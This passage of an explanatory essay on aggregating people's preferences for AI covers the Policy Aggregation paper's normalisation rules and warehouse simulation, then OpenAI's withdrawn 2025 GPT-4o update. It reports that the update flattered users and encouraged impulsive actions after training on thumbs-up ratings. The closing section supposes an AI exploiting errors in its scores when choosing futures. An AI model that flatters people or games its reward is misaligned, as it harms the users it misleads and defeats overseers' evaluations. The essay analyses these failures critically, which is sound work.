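A system that has learned each person's reward function perfectly still needs to put those functions on a common scale. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) considers AI systems that make a long series of decisions on behalf of several people. If such a system adds up everyone's rewards and picks the policy, or plan of action, with the highest total, the result depends on the scale of each person's rewards, as it did in Ann and Ben's choice between a pool and a hall. A system that learns people's rewards by watching how they act can't tell which scale is right.

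The authors rescale each person's results to run from 0 to 1, but they don't maximise the average. They measure how good a policy is for someone by the share of all possible policies that the person likes less. A policy at 0.7 is better for that person than 70% of the alternatives. Multiplying all the person's rewards by the same positive number doesn't change this measure.

They use this measure to define several rules for choosing a policy. One rule picks the policy that makes the lowest share anyone gets as high as possible. There is always a policy that everyone likes at least as much as about 37% of the alternatives, and often there is a much better one. Another rule gives each group veto power in proportion to its size. Tom, as one of ten villagers, could veto the tenth of policies that are worst for him. This would protect him if less than a tenth of all policies would ruin him, but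 if half would, he couldn't veto them all.

Alamdari and colleagues tested these rules in a simulation in which an inspector can visit only one of five warehouses at a time. A warehouse left alone may become risky and then have an accident. In one version, each of five people cares about a different warehouse, and their penalties for accidents are on different scales. After the simulation, the researchers rescaled everyone's results from 0 to 1 and measured how equal they were. The Gini index is 0 when everyone does equally well and rises with inequality. The geometric mean, the fifth root of the product of the five results, falls sharply if anyone does badly:

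| Rule | Gini index | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total of raw rewards | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Best result for the worst-off person, in raw rewards | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Borda count over all policies | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| Highest lowest share | 0.02 | 0.54 |

The rule that maximised total reward almost ignored one person. This shows what can go wrong with raw rewards, but it doesn't test the average bounded utility objective, because the rule added up the rewards without rescaling them. Range normalisation would have removed the differences in scale, so averaging the normalised rewards might have done much better.

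Counting policies has its own drawbacks. Most possible ways of running the warehouses are probably poor, so a policy could be better than 90% of them and still be bad. The measure also ignores how much better one policy is than another. If all but the worst 1% of policies keep someone alive and comfortable, the difference between that 1% and the rest may matter more to that person than all the other differences combined.

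### Thumbs up for flattery

An update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 shows how training on people's ratings can go wrong. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's instructions two days later, and then restored the previous version, which took about another day.

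OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of rewards for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. An update to GPT‑4o added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI also said that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers. Its earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

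A thumbs-up is similar to the satisfaction score in Dolores's proposal. The person gives it just after reading the answer, when the flattery has had its effect. Asking for a rating a month later might help, because someone who followed reckless advice might regret it by then. But a month of flattery could change what a person wants from a chatbot.

Collecting ratings from more people wouldn't help either, because averaging doesn't remove a bias that people share, and many people like being told that they are right.

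OpenAI's tests before the release had a similar weakness. Its trial with a small number of users relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings as the training, so flattery could raise the score in both. Those users seemed to like the update, and the automated evaluations generally looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests measured flattery specifically. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results and later called this the wrong decision.

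The case shows that a modest change in how a company uses ratings may be enough to push a system towards pleasing people in ways that harm them. It doesn't show how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI made several changes at once and didn't publish a test of each one separately. It also doesn't show that the model was trying to manipulate anyone, since training simply made it more likely to give answers that people rated highly.

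### Choosing texts and choosing futures

High agreement with a statement is weak evidence that people would accept the results of acting on it. A person can read all of a statement before rating it, but to rate a new speed limit, they would also need to know how many accidents it would prevent and how much longer trips would take. People can also endorse a statement that calls for lower taxes and better hospitals, but an AI that has to set a budget may be unable to provide both.

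Mistakes about texts are also easy to find and correct. Bakker and colleagues could show a statement to the group and learn within minutes whether the reward model had correctly predicted their agreement. OpenAI noticed the flattery and restored the old model within a few days. If an AI uses a wrong prediction to choose a future, people may not discover the mistake until they are living in that future, when it may be impossible to reverse.

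Bakker and colleagues' system chose from only 16 candidate statements, which limited how much it could exploit errors in the scores. If all 16 were equally good, the winner's score would usually be too high by about 1.8 times the typical error, compared with nearly five times in the earlier example of a million futures. An AI searching possible futures could consider far more than a million, including many unlike anything in its training data, where its errors would probably be larger.

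Finally, people who dislike a statement can reject it and go on living as before, and the statement doesn't change who is in the group or how many people there are. An AI that chooses futures could affect all of these things, so it could raise its score in ways that none of these systems could.
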